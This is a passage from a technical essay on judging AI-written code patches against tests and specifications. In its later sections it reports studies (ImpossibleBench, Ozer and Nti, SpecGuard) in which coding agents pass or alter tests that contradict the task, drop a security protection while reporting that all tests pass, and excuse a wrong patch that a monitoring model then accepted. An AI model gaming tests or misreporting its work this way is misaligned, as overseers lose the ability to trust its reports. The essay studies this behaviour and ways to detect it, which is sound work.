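Because the buggy code is available during a repair, Xu and Wu could also test whether agents do better when they learn whether their checks pass or fail on it. They ran every task twice under each of three conditions.

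In the baseline, the agent worked without interruption. In the reminder condition, each new passing check triggered a message that a pass may cover only part of the issue, advising the agent to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the feedback condition, the software first ran the check on the original buggy code and included the result in the message, for example that the check also passes on the original code and so does not distinguish it from the current version. The reminder condition let Xu and Wu separate the effect of this result from the effect of a prompt to think again.

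| Share of runs | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch submitted on uninformative passes alone | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one pass on a test that the buggy code fails | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Task solved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Feedback reduced submissions based only on uninformative passes by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had chosen 10 points as the smallest effect of practical interest, because an effect that large would change which patches people accept. The estimate is below this threshold, but the interval includes it. Feedback therefore very probably helps, but perhaps not enough to matter in practice. It adds little time, since the replays took a median of 11 seconds per run.

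Xu and Wu attribute about a third of the total improvement over the baseline to the reminder. I would not rely on that share, because the reminder's effect of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance.

Repair success did not detectably change. Agents given feedback solved 0.5 points more tasks than agents given the reminder, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.7. Chen and colleagues also saw no significant change when they varied how many test files agents wrote. If the better checks had exposed many wrong patches and the agents had corrected them, they should have solved more tasks. Either most of these checks ran on patches that were already right, or they missed the errors in the others.

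Two smaller repeats of the experiment, each on the same 20 tasks, gave weaker results. In one, the agent had to submit a plan first and go through a verification phase before finishing. Only 8.3% of its baseline runs ended on uninformative passes alone, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks in the main experiment, so feedback had little room to improve the rate. The other used a second OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, whose baseline rate was 40.5%. The reminder lowered this by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result brought no further gain. This repeat doesn't confirm the main result, but it also doesn't show that replay results are useless to the second model, because the interval for their added effect runs from a 16-point improvement to a 21-point deterioration.

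### Why a reproduction test is not a full check

Even if an agent does everything this feedback encourages and runs a proper reproduction test, such as `pages(10, 5) == 2`, candidates B and C still pass it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the change from fail to pass shows only that the test distinguishes two particular versions of the program. The test may cover only one example of the required behaviour, and it may depend on a name or message that a different correct patch would not share.

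*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* illustrates the first weakness with a SymPy bug. A function that prints formulas left out the brackets around certain denominators, which changed the formula's meaning. The developer's patch corrected the faulty type check. A wrong patch left that check alone and simplified the formula before printing, so the form that triggered the bug no longer appeared. Both patches passed a reproduction test that required only that the output differ from the known wrong text. When another test required the exact output for two formulas, only the developer's patch passed.

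*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) also measured how much this strictness matters. For each of 1,104 generated reproduction tests for real issues, the researchers had a language model write faulty variations of the reference patch and counted how many passed the generated test but failed the developer's test. They split the tests at the median by this count and gave them to a repair agent as guidance. With the stricter half, the share of solved tasks rose from 67.3% to 75.8%. With the laxer half, it stayed at 69.5%. The developer's tests defined both strictness and success, which favored generated tests that resembled them on both measures. The result still shows that two tests can meet the same fail-to-pass criterion but differ in how much they help a repair.

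### Filtering patches with reproduction tests

Reproduction tests can also filter finished patches. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) adapted SWE-bench to ask models for a test that reproduces an issue instead of a fix. The best agent they tried succeeded on 18.5% of a 276-task subset. They then had an agent write both fixes and tests, and kept only the fixes that passed all its generated tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct by the official tests, more than double the share before filtering. However, only 20% of the correct fixes survived the filter.

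Those results come from models of the GPT-4 generation, and both patches and tests have improved since. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger test generator on patches from leading SWE-bench Verified systems. For the top system, tests written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised precision from 74.2% to 78.8%, at a recall of 72.6%.

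The recall is far better, but the gain looks smaller when counted in patches. Of 100 patches by that system, about 74 are correct and 26 are wrong. The filter keeps about 54 of the correct patches and 14 of the wrong ones, so it discards about 20 correct patches to remove 11 or 12 wrong ones. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by only about 1.3, compared with 9.8 for the invented test suite in the earlier example.

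### Judging many patches for the same bug

The reference patch and the buggy code are only one correct and one incorrect version of the program, so *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests against many patches for each issue. The benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents. The 27,749 patches that pass the official tests count as correct. The average task has about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches.

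A generated test suite meets the benchmark's joint criterion for a task only if it reproduces the issue, passes on every patch in the correct pool and fails on every patch in the incorrect pool.

Of the 12 agent configurations, the one using gpt-5.6-sol scored highest on the joint criterion. Its suites reproduced the issue on 59.29% of the tasks and met the joint criterion on 9.21% (57 of 619), with a 95% confidence interval from 6.95% to 11.47%. Claude Opus 5 reproduced the issue more often, on 68.17% of the tasks, but met the joint criterion on only 7.11%. Lu and colleagues found that the difference between these two joint scores could be due to chance, so there is stronger evidence that the scores are low than that gpt-5.6-sol is better.

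The joint score depends heavily on which patches are in the pools. The two visible tests for `pages` would meet the criterion if the pools held only Candidate A and a wrong patch that returns `total // per_page`, since that patch gives 2 pages for 11 items. With Candidate B also in the incorrect pool, the same tests would fail it.

Pool size has a similar effect. If a suite classified each patch correctly with probability 0.99, independently, it would classify all 10 patches in a pool correctly about 90% of the time, but all 133 patches in a larger pool only about 26% of the time. Real verdicts are not independent, because many patches share a mistake. But Lu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and, if a pool was still too large, kept a varied selection, which makes it harder to classify every patch correctly. They also dropped issues that their trial agents consistently reproduced, so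 neither the 59.29% nor the 9.21% applies to ordinary bugs.

The averages over patches are more useful to a reviewer judging how much evidence one pass provides. The gpt-5.6-sol suites rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches on the average task and accepted 50.20% of correct ones. If we take those averages at face value, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by at least 4.4. That is useful evidence, even though few of the suites are complete checks.

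The labels are another source of error, because "correct" here means that a patch passes the official tests. Wu and colleagues point out that those tests can mislabel patches by accepting a wrong one or rejecting a valid alternative. A generated suite then loses credit for judging such a patch properly. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this by using a language model's assessment and a manual review to remove tasks with weak or overly specific official tests.

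Some disagreements remained, for example on a task from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a global setting listed several network addresses. The generated test reproduced the issue, but it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. On this task it rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. The benchmark counts both disagreements as mistakes in the generated test, but the issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting.

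## Limiting a test's authority to the declared specification

Running more tests can't resolve the disagreement over Caddy, because the issue doesn't cover either point. A patch that fails the official tests or the generated test may still meet every requirement in the issue. This suggests that a test should be used to accept or reject a patch only where the declared specification settles the result the test checks for.

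The rule follows from defining a correct patch as one that meets the specification on every input the specification covers. For a given input, let R be the set of results that the specification allows and D the set of results that the test accepts. A patch fails the test when its result lies outside D. A reviewer can be sure from the failure alone that the patch is wrong only if D contains all of R, because otherwise a correct patch could produce an allowed result that the test rejects.

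D can also be larger than R. Every correct patch passes the assertion `pages(10, 5) >= 2`, so a patch that fails it is incorrect, but the buggy code returns 3 and also passes. The rule therefore protects correct patches from rejection but does not strengthen a weak test.

*TestJack* similarly assumes that the tests in every well-formed benchmark task assert only behaviour that the task text requires. In a repair, somebody has to check this. The rule still allows held-out tests. According to *Relic* (2026), an evaluator may keep individual tests secret, but not the requirements they check. If the published rules tell a program's author to support every valid JSON file, a secret JSON file is a fair test, but a YAML file would add a requirement.

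### Labelling each assertion

A reviewer can apply the rule to one assertion at a time:

1. Write down the input and the result that the assertion demands.
2. Find every sentence in the declared specification that covers this input, and copy it word for word.
3. Label the assertion *entailed* if every result those sentences allow would satisfy it, *contradicted* if none would, and *undetermined* if some would and others would not. An input that no sentence covers also makes the assertion undetermined.

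Here are four assertions about `pages`:

| Assertion | What the specification settles | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `pages(15, 5) == 3` | C1 requires "the least whole number p such that p times `per_page` is at least `total`", which is 3 | entailed |
| `pages(10, 5) == 3` | the same sentence of C1 gives 2 | contradicted |
| `pages(-1, 5) == 0` | nothing: C1 covers "a `total` of zero or more" and C2 covers a `per_page` below 1 | undetermined |
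| `pages(10, 0)` raises `ValueError` with the text "per_page must be at least 1" | C2 requires `ValueError`, and no rule fixes the text | error type entailed, text undetermined |

The assertion about −1 would fail a correct patch that raised an error for negative totals without breaking either rule. The assertion is tempting to keep because the buggy code and candidates A and B all return 0, while candidate C returns −1 and fails. But candidate C should be rejected for its results on 7 and 20 items.

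The assertion about the error text checks both the exception type and the wording, so the reviewer should split it into two assertions. A patch that raises `ValueError` with different wording then passes the important one, which checks the exception type.

Copying every relevant sentence can also expose a fault in the specification. For `pages(0, 0)`, a literal reading of C1 gives zero pages, because zero pages hold zero items, but C2 requires an error. No result satisfies both sentences as written. Most readers would treat C2 as an exception to C1, but none of the labels is reliable until someone limits C1 to page sizes of at least 1.

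Entailment also depends on how people read the specification. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an issue reporting that `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0. The tests also require `round_half(-2.5)` to return −3.0, and the paper instructs its judging model to treat this as the only reasonable reading. But a function that always rounds halves upward returns 3.0 and −2.0, which fits the issue equally well. It helps to look for a second reading before calling an assertion entailed.

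### Requiring a quotation

Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used quotations to enforce a similar distinction in *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark for writing test suites for whole command-line programs, not for repair. They needed a detailed specification for each of 165 existing programs. To improve each draft specification, they had an agent write tests from it and ran those tests on the original program.

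When a test failed on the original program, another agent had to explain why:

- To blame the test, it had to copy the sentence that showed the expected result did not follow from the specification.
- To call the specification contradictory, it had to copy the misleading sentence and report what the program really did.
- If no sentence addressed the behaviour, it had to record a gap in the specification.

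The instructions required each quotation to match the specification exactly, or the verdict would be discarded. Egashira and colleagues corrected the specification and repeated the process until the specification accounted for fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures.

A literal match proves only that the sentence exists. The agent can still misread it, though a reviewer can now check the reading in a few seconds. Egashira and colleagues treated the original program as right and changed the specification when the two contradicted each other, so, as they acknowledge, their specifications inherit the program's bugs. A repair needs a different response to a contradiction, because the program is in doubt and is judged against the specification.

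### Acting on the label

If an assertion is entailed, a patch that fails it is wrong and the reviewer can reject it.

If the sentence quoted from the specification contradicts an assertion, the test needs correcting. The reviewer should keep the input, because it may expose a bug, and work out a new expected value from the quoted sentence. Correcting `pages(10, 5) == 3` gives `pages(10, 5) == 2`, which is the reproduction test. A repair agent would have to keep the bug to pass the uncorrected test.

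If an assertion is undetermined, someone with authority over the program has to choose the behaviour and write it into the specification. The choice can change which patches are correct. If the new rule is that a negative `total` counts as zero, the specification entails both `pages(-1, 5) == 0` and `pages(-10, 5) == 0`. Candidate A returns −2 for the second call, so it needs another edit. If the new rule is that a negative `total` raises `ValueError`, the specification contradicts both assertions. Until somebody decides, the test can keep running and its result can go to the reviewer, but a failure should not block the patch.

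### What counts as declared

The declared specification has to be a named set of texts that the patch's author could read. For a bug fix, it usually includes the issue and the project's documentation. It may also include interface descriptions, which give the names, parameters and return types that other code relies on, and requirements added by maintainers or benchmark builders. These texts can conflict, for instance when the documentation describes the behaviour reported as a bug, so the project must also decide which text takes precedence.

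Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuardBench* that issues describe a symptom and leave the intended behaviour implicit. Documentation is often not much more explicit. Egashira and colleagues asked an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol to write test suites for 30 programs with extensive documentation, giving it either the developers' documentation or the researchers' own detailed specification. With the documentation instead of the specification, the share of tests that the original program passed fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the share of planted faults that the tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The comparison favours the detailed specifications, because the researchers derived them from the same reference tests that they used to design the faults. Even so, a drop that large suggests that ordinary documentation leaves many results unspecified.

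### Tests that record unwritten intent

The main objection to the rule is that if real specifications are so incomplete, most existing tests check behavior that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer who disregards them loses years of accumulated knowledge. For example, a maintainer might have added `pages(-1, 5) == 0` after a negative total crashed a customer's website, and the test might be the only record of that decision.

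But the maintainer could also have run the code and copied the output into the test file, and the line would look the same. The file's history, a linked issue or the code that calls `pages` may show which happened. An existing test is therefore evidence of intent, often good evidence, and whoever amends the specification should take it seriously. Letting the test reject patches on its own assumes that someone has already weighed that evidence.

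Limiting a test's authority this way takes human attention, but less than it first appears. If a patch passes an assertion that the specification leaves undetermined, the assertion doesn't block the patch, so nobody has to settle it before accepting the patch. Tests aimed at the bug need labels whether the patch passes or fails them, because a patch that passes an assertion the specification contradicts is certainly wrong.

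A project can reduce the work further by declaring a default, for example that any behaviour the issue and documentation do not cover must stay as it was. The specification then entails many existing tests. Benchmarks that require all pass-to-pass tests to pass rely on something like this default without stating it. The drawback is that Candidate A would be wrong for returning −2 for `pages(-10, 5)`, where the old code returned −1, although neither is a sensible number of pages.

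Tests that a repair agent writes for itself deserve less weight as evidence of intent, because they can reflect only what the model assumed. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026), a study of repair by language models, describes generated tests whose expected results match the model's patch but contradict the developer's fix.

### Giving the tester the rules

If testers have to guess results that the specification leaves open, they should do better once they can read the rules. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested this on function-level code generation in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. They wrote 26 small Python tasks. In 18 of them, a short ticket describes the ordinary case but omits rules about unusual inputs, such as when the function should raise an error.

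In each run, a code model wrote a function from the ticket alone, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote tests for it. The tester received the ticket and either an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases (the baseline) or the full list of rules. Both conditions used the same functions and the same number of tests. The code model then revised its function in response to the failures, for one round when the tester had the rules and up to two in the baseline. The final version was evaluated on a hand-written test suite that no model saw.

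On the eight core tasks, 62% of the functions were correct at the end of the baseline, compared with 100% when the tester had the rules. The gain was 38 percentage points for each of three code models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8). On 12 tasks with other companies' models in every role, the gain was 28 points for GPT-5.3-codex and 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The prompt with the rules differed from the baseline in more than content, because it also split the rules into a list and asked for one test per rule. Haeri and Ghelichi separated these effects by counting how many of 30 faulty functions each kind of prompt caught:

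| What the tester received | Faulty functions caught |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 of 30 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Ticket, and a request to plan a list of behaviours and test each | 2 of 30 |
| Ticket, and an instruction to cover edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Ticket, and the rules as one paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Ticket, and the rules as a list with one test each | 30 of 30 |

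Most of the difference came from the content of the rules. All three misses with the paragraph were in one task, where the tester had the right rule but did not choose an input that broke it.

The rules also reduced false alarms, which are tests that fail a correct function. On three tasks with trickier behaviour, the false-alarm rate was 33% in the baseline and 0% with the rules. The whole difference came from one input to `excel_column`, which converts a number to a spreadsheet column name. All three baseline test suites asserted that 0 should produce an error, but the reference function returns an empty string. The specification covers only positive integers, so that assertion is undetermined under the labels above, and neither result is more correct than the other.

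A broader check used eight functions from Python's standard library, with the real library as the oracle. The tests rejected correct functions in 23 of 34 checks without the rules and rejected none with them.

A wrong expected value does more damage when the code model acts on it. In a task that formats durations, the rules omit units that are zero, so one hour is "1h". The baseline tester gave "1h 0m 0s" as the expected value, and the code model revised its functions to match. None of the final functions were correct, whereas all of them were when the tester had the rules.

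### How far the result extends

Part of the 38 points comes from passing on missing requirements. The hidden suite checked rules that the code model's ticket left out, and the code model received those rules through the tests written from them. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden suite is broader than the rules and that tests written from the rules caught only 9 of 12 faulty functions on four further tasks. This shows that the tests and the hidden suite were not identical, but the code model still had information that it lacked in the baseline. That makes it harder to estimate from the experiment how much code improves with better tests, though it matters less for the question of where a tester gets expected values.

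The size of the effect is also less stable than the headline result suggests. When the researchers repeated the baseline on the same functions through a different interface, Sonnet 4.6 caught all the faulty functions without the rules, compared with 18 of 30 in the main experiment. In the same repeat, Opus 4.8 caught 50% without the rules and 100% with them.

The rules brought no gain on algorithmic problems. On eight such tasks, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts, so the tests had nothing to catch. On 24 problems from HumanEval, the models wrote 22 faulty functions in 360 attempts, and the tests caught 13 of these with the rules and 14 without them. Haeri and Ghelichi limit their claim to small functions with omitted edge-case rules and did not test repairs in whole repositories.

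When Sonnet 4.6 derived the rules from the tickets, the resulting tests raised no false alarms but caught only 47% of the faulty functions. When the model was asked for error and boundary conditions first, the tests caught all the faulty functions, but false alarms rose to 33%. One invented rule made Roman numerals case-sensitive, so a test rejected a function for accepting "iv". These results support sending undetermined cases to a person, since the model could find the open questions but sometimes answered them wrongly.

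A small pilot comes closer to repair because it uses real bugs, though it did not involve repairing them. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten bugs from the Lang project in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes. For each bug, they compared the code before and after the fix and wrote a plain-language requirement describing the intended change. Five language models then had to write code that gives the expected result, using only the requirement and some basic details of the method.

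The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own reading of the requirement on an average of 88.9% of test cases, and with the actual program on 85.9%. Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the program, but only by two to three percentage points. The pilot covered only ten bugs, too few to draw firm conclusions from that gap, and the researchers wrote both the requirements and the expected results. Still, it suggests that models can derive many expected values from a requirement without seeing the code. Rules about numeric types were the hardest, and every model did poorly on one such bug.

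### Matching the check to the clause

An entailed assertion can still be too weak for the sentence it is meant to enforce. Zhong and colleagues studied this with 291 single requirements from features in 13 Python repositories. This is again evidence about checking features, not about repair. They sorted the requirements by what a check has to observe, and two fitted none of the types:

| Type of requirement | Share | What a check has to observe |
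|---|---|---|
| Functional postcondition | 49.1% | the returned value, compared with the inputs |
| Input validation | 17.9% | the error, warning or error value for stated inputs |
| Interaction protocol | 11.0% | which other components the function calls, and with what |
| Interface signature | 7.9% | the declared parameter names, types and defaults |
| State postcondition | 6.2% | stored data after the call, compared with the data before it or the inputs |
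| Frame condition | 4.8% | data that the call must leave unchanged |
| Relational property | 1.7% | the results of two or more runs, compared with each other |
| Call order | 0.7% | the sequence of events within one run |

The documentation for the plotting library seaborn states that `Plot.on` returns a copy and leaves the original plot unchanged. One faulty version returned a copy but also changed the original. A test that checks only the returned object would pass on this version.

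For each task, Zhong and colleagues gave four agents a requirement and a reference implementation, and each agent wrote checks and inputs to run them on. The researchers ran the checks on the reference, on a version that broke the requirement and on other versions that satisfied it. The agents caught the broken version on 65.3% to 81.8% of tasks, but they also rejected an acceptable version on 15.1% to 26.8%. They got every verdict right on 45.0% to 62.9% of tasks. Those last rates could be too high, because each task used only a few versions and others might have exposed more mistakes.

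One successful check shows how to respect a gap in the specification. The requirement, from the astronomy library Astropy, was that a function raises `TypeError` if its argument is not None, a string or a certain kind of object. The check demanded the error for every other kind of argument. For the three listed kinds, it ran the function and asserted nothing. The same approach works for `pages`:

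```python
def check(total, per_page):
    if per_page < 1:                 # C2, with any error text
        try:
            pages(total, per_page)
        except ValueError:
            return
        raise AssertionError("C2 requires ValueError")
    if total >= 0:                   # C1
        p = pages(total, per_page)
        assert p % 1 == 0            # p is a whole number
        assert (p - 1) * per_page < total <= p * per_page
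    # negative total: no rule applies, so there is no assertion
```

The last assertion checks that p pages are enough and that p - 1 pages are too few, which is what "least" means in C1. It needs no list of expected values, and candidates B and C fail it on 20 items.

Tests that stay within the specification can still miss many faults. In the main *TestSuiteBench* experiment, agents wrote test suites for whole programs from detailed specifications. The original programs passed 96.1% of the tests by Claude Opus 5 and 94.3% of those by GPT-6 Astra. But these suites caught only 55.5% and 50.1% of the planted faults, each of which broke a single requirement, and the other four agents caught fewer than 40%. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to run hardly changed its score, so unclear specifications are probably not the main cause of the missed faults. Sol's tests often missed combinations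 of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, but Sol tested it with only one.

Agents that can see the code may also write checks that depart from the specification. Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiment on 100 tasks, but showed the agents the broken version as the reference. Although the agents were told to follow the requirement and not the code, the share of tasks on which every verdict was correct fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Their checks rejected the correct implementation on 12% to 41% of the tasks, up from 0% to 15%.

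Haeri and Ghelichi found the same weakness only when the tester lacked the rules. When they added the faulty function to the prompt, the tester without the rules went from catching 7 of 24 faulty functions to catching none, while the tester with the rules still caught all 24. Their functions were short and most of the missing rules concerned simple input checks, which may be why the rules were enough to prevent the weakness there but not in the larger repositories.

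## When the tests contradict the specification

If the tests for `pages` include the contradicted assertion `pages(10, 5) == 3`, no patch can both meet C1 and pass them all. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, call a task conflicted when no program can satisfy both its description and its tests. (SpecGuard and SpecGuardBench are separate projects.)

A task is conflicted if even one assertion contradicts the specification, however many of the others are right. A test that fails on the existing code doesn't indicate a conflict, because every reproduction test does that. An assertion about behavior the specification doesn't cover creates no conflict on its own, but two of them can. If one test requires `pages(-1, 5)` to return 0 and another requires it to raise `ValueError`, no program can pass both, even though the specification allows either result. A reviewer who checks assertions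 one at a time would miss this conflict.

Some conflicts are accidents, such as a miscalculated expected value. Others could be deliberate, since anyone who can edit a project's tests can steer an agent that obeys those tests. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a run in which the task required the agent to preserve a security protection, but an altered test contradicted the task. The agent dropped the protection in its patch and reported that all tests passed.

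### Which one should win

The argument for trusting the tests is that developers rerun them after every change and so notice when tests and code disagree, while documentation can be wrong for years without anything failing. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports from experience that specifications stay accurate if tests check them and become outdated if only people read them. Some benchmarks treat the tests as authoritative by design. For BOBA-Bench, which measures agents on long chains of coding requests, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had a language model write each specification from the developers' tests, with the issue text only as an aid.

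But rerunning a test confirms only that it matches the code. If somebody copied the expected value of 3 from the output of the buggy `pages`, the test will keep passing until someone fixes the bug.

A description is a better guide than a test to what people wanted, and it can explain why a result is right, which an expected value in a test file cannot. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) treats the specification as the stable record of a program, but sets the standard that two engineers or two models building from it independently should produce the same observable behaviour. Few issue reports would meet that standard. The person who filed the issue may also have misunderstood the program, and a test may record a decision the maintainers made after writing the documentation.

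Users may depend on deployed behaviour even when it is wrong. A customer's website may already subtract the extra page that `pages` returns, and the correct fix would break that site. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) advises telling agents to follow the conventions in the existing code when the documentation disagrees, and to report each inconsistency. With that instruction, two agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The advice suits coding conventions, where an out-of-date instruction file is often the problem. In a repair, though, the deployed behaviour is what someone has complained about, and always preserving it would make it impossible to fix bugs.

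An agent can also stop and report the conflict. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a tool that checks the specification against the code after every recorded change and blocks further work if they disagree. Often only the maintainers know whether the test or the specification is out of date, so stopping makes sense when a wrong guess would do more harm than a delay. However, the maintainers have to review each report, and every false alarm delays a sound task.

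An agent doesn't always have to stop work to report a contradiction. For `pages`, it can submit Candidate A, leave the contradicted test failing and quote C1 in its report. The patch is then correct according to the declared specification, and the maintainers can still decide that the specification was wrong.

### What models do with altered tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines how agents handle tasks whose tests contradict the specification. The researchers took repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and function-writing tasks from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected value, such as replacing `pages(10, 5) == 2` with `pages(10, 5) == 3`. The conflicting version keeps the original assertion and adds the contradictory one beside it. For the repair tasks, the researchers kept only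 altered tests that failed on both the developer's fix and the unchanged code, which left 349 tasks. The 103 function-writing tasks had no such check.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten submissions with feedback on failures. They were instructed to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

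GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and the eight models averaged 38%. Pass rates were much lower on function-writing tasks under the same kind of instructions, with GPT-5 passing only 2.9% of the one-off version. Agents satisfied the altered tests more often on repair tasks that were easy in their original form, so bug difficulty does not explain the behaviour.

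The researchers count every pass as a violation of the description, which is slightly too strict. The developer's fix fails the altered test, so the test rejects one correct patch, but the description might allow other patches that pass. Biyani and Dvijotham sorted 349 SWE-bench tests altered in the same style and found that 51 (15%) check behaviour that the issue never specifies. An agent that passes one of those tests may not have violated the description.

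Even in the conflicting version, it can be possible to satisfy both assertions. In the paper's example, from Astropy, one assertion checks an error message for the name of a missing attribute, and the added one checks it for the name of a property. The testing tool searches for each name anywhere in the message, so a message that contains both would pass. Such cases could lower the rates somewhat, but they could hardly account for half of all tasks.

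Instructions mattered most on the function-writing tasks. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% when the prompt asked them to implement the specification and pass all tests. The rates stayed above 85% when the prompt left out the request to pass the tests, so the models usually followed the tests when they weren't told which took priority. The strictest prompt told the models to stop at a flawed test and not to fit the code to it, and the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The strict wording helped much less on the repair tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

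Letting the agents end a run by flagging the task for a human helped the OpenAI models more. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting repair tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original, solvable tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker.

The argument from deployed behaviour can also excuse a wrong patch, as one run shows. The task was to make Django's MySQL code use two new option names instead of the deprecated ones, but the altered test required a deprecated name to take precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and called this backward compatibility. A second model, which was checking the run for violations, accepted the explanation, although no one had shown that any user depended on the old order.

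### Results on newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on current models, but tested function-level code generation instead of repair. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as checking for a palindrome, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent had to implement the specification without changing the test file. They also stated in the prompt that the task "is accepted when all tests pass". Each model attempted every task six times, with different added messages about earlier failures, a possible shutdown or a human auditor.

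| Model | Runs that satisfied or altered the contradictory test | Reports that clearly explained the conflict, among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to count |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | none to count |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |
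| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |

Ozer and Nti added the last two models after the planned experiment. The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 runs.

The researchers then added an instruction to follow the specification when a test contradicts it, leave the test failing, and explain the conflict. In 280 runs across all seven models, no agent satisfied or altered the contradictory test, and agents reported the conflict in 279 runs. In the matching runs without the instruction, the rate for the other five models had been 88%.

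Ozer and Nti call the original behaviour cheating, but note that the first prompt gave a goal and a rule without ranking them. An agent therefore had some basis for choosing the tests. It had less excuse for not reporting the conflict, since two judging models found that the agent had recognised it in 97% of these runs.

One sentence may not work as well in a repair. These functions are a few lines long and the contradiction is plain. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5 still passed 54% under strict instructions. Biyani and Dvijotham report a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, but they don't describe the experiment, so it is hard to know what instructions the agent had.

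### Proving a conflict before the repair begins

These instructions work only if the agent notices the conflict and acts on it. SpecGuard looks for the conflict before any repair agent starts. It treats the description as the authority and assumes nobody has tampered with it, but allows that the tests and the existing code may both be wrong. It writes its formal texts in Lean, which has a built-in proof checker and which Amrollahi and colleagues also used.

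One of its examples is a Django task in which a date format should print every year with four digits, so year 1 should appear as "0001", but the altered test expects "001".

1. A model reads the issue and explores the code, but cannot see the tests. It writes a formal specification as a small Lean program, which here adds zeros to the front of the year until it has four digits. If it could see the tests, it might copy their mistake.
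2. A separate model call translates the tests into Lean. It records the scenario (format the year 1) and the expected result ("001"), under instructions not to judge or repair anything.
3. A third call writes a connector, a piece of code that feeds each test's input to the formal specification and compares the result with the expected one. It must build the input without using the expected result. If the specification cannot express the scenario, the connector has to return "unsupported".
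4. Lean runs the comparison. The specification gives "0001" and the test expects "001", so Lean accepts a proof that every translated test is supported and at least one fails.

If Spec and Test are the formal versions of the specification and the test, the certified claim is ¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)), which means that no program f satisfies both. The proof is simple because Lean only has to run the specification on fixed values. The hard part is producing formal versions that match each other and their sources.

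SpecGuard returns one of three verdicts: conflict, no conflict or inconclusive. If running the formal specification reveals a disagreement that Lean does not certify, SpecGuard still counts it as a detected conflict.

### How many conflicts it finds

Biyani and Dvijotham tested four models on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the best certification rate was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also compared SpecGuard with a model judge, an agent that inspects the code and tests and decides by majority vote over five judgements. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

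| Outcome | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered task: conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Altered task: conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered task: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original task: false positive | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but SpecGuard called far fewer conflicted tasks sound. This is because it returned "inconclusive" for about a third of the tasks, while the judge labeled every task it didn't flag as sound. Whether this is an advantage depends on what a team does with the inconclusive cases. A team that holds them back for a person to check stops about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

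The false positives matter more outside the experiment, where most tasks are probably sound. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 tasks are conflicted. SpecGuard would flag about 28 of the conflicted tasks and 57 of the sound ones, so only a third of its flags would be right. The judge would flag about 30 conflicted tasks and 22 sound ones, so 58% of its flags would be right.

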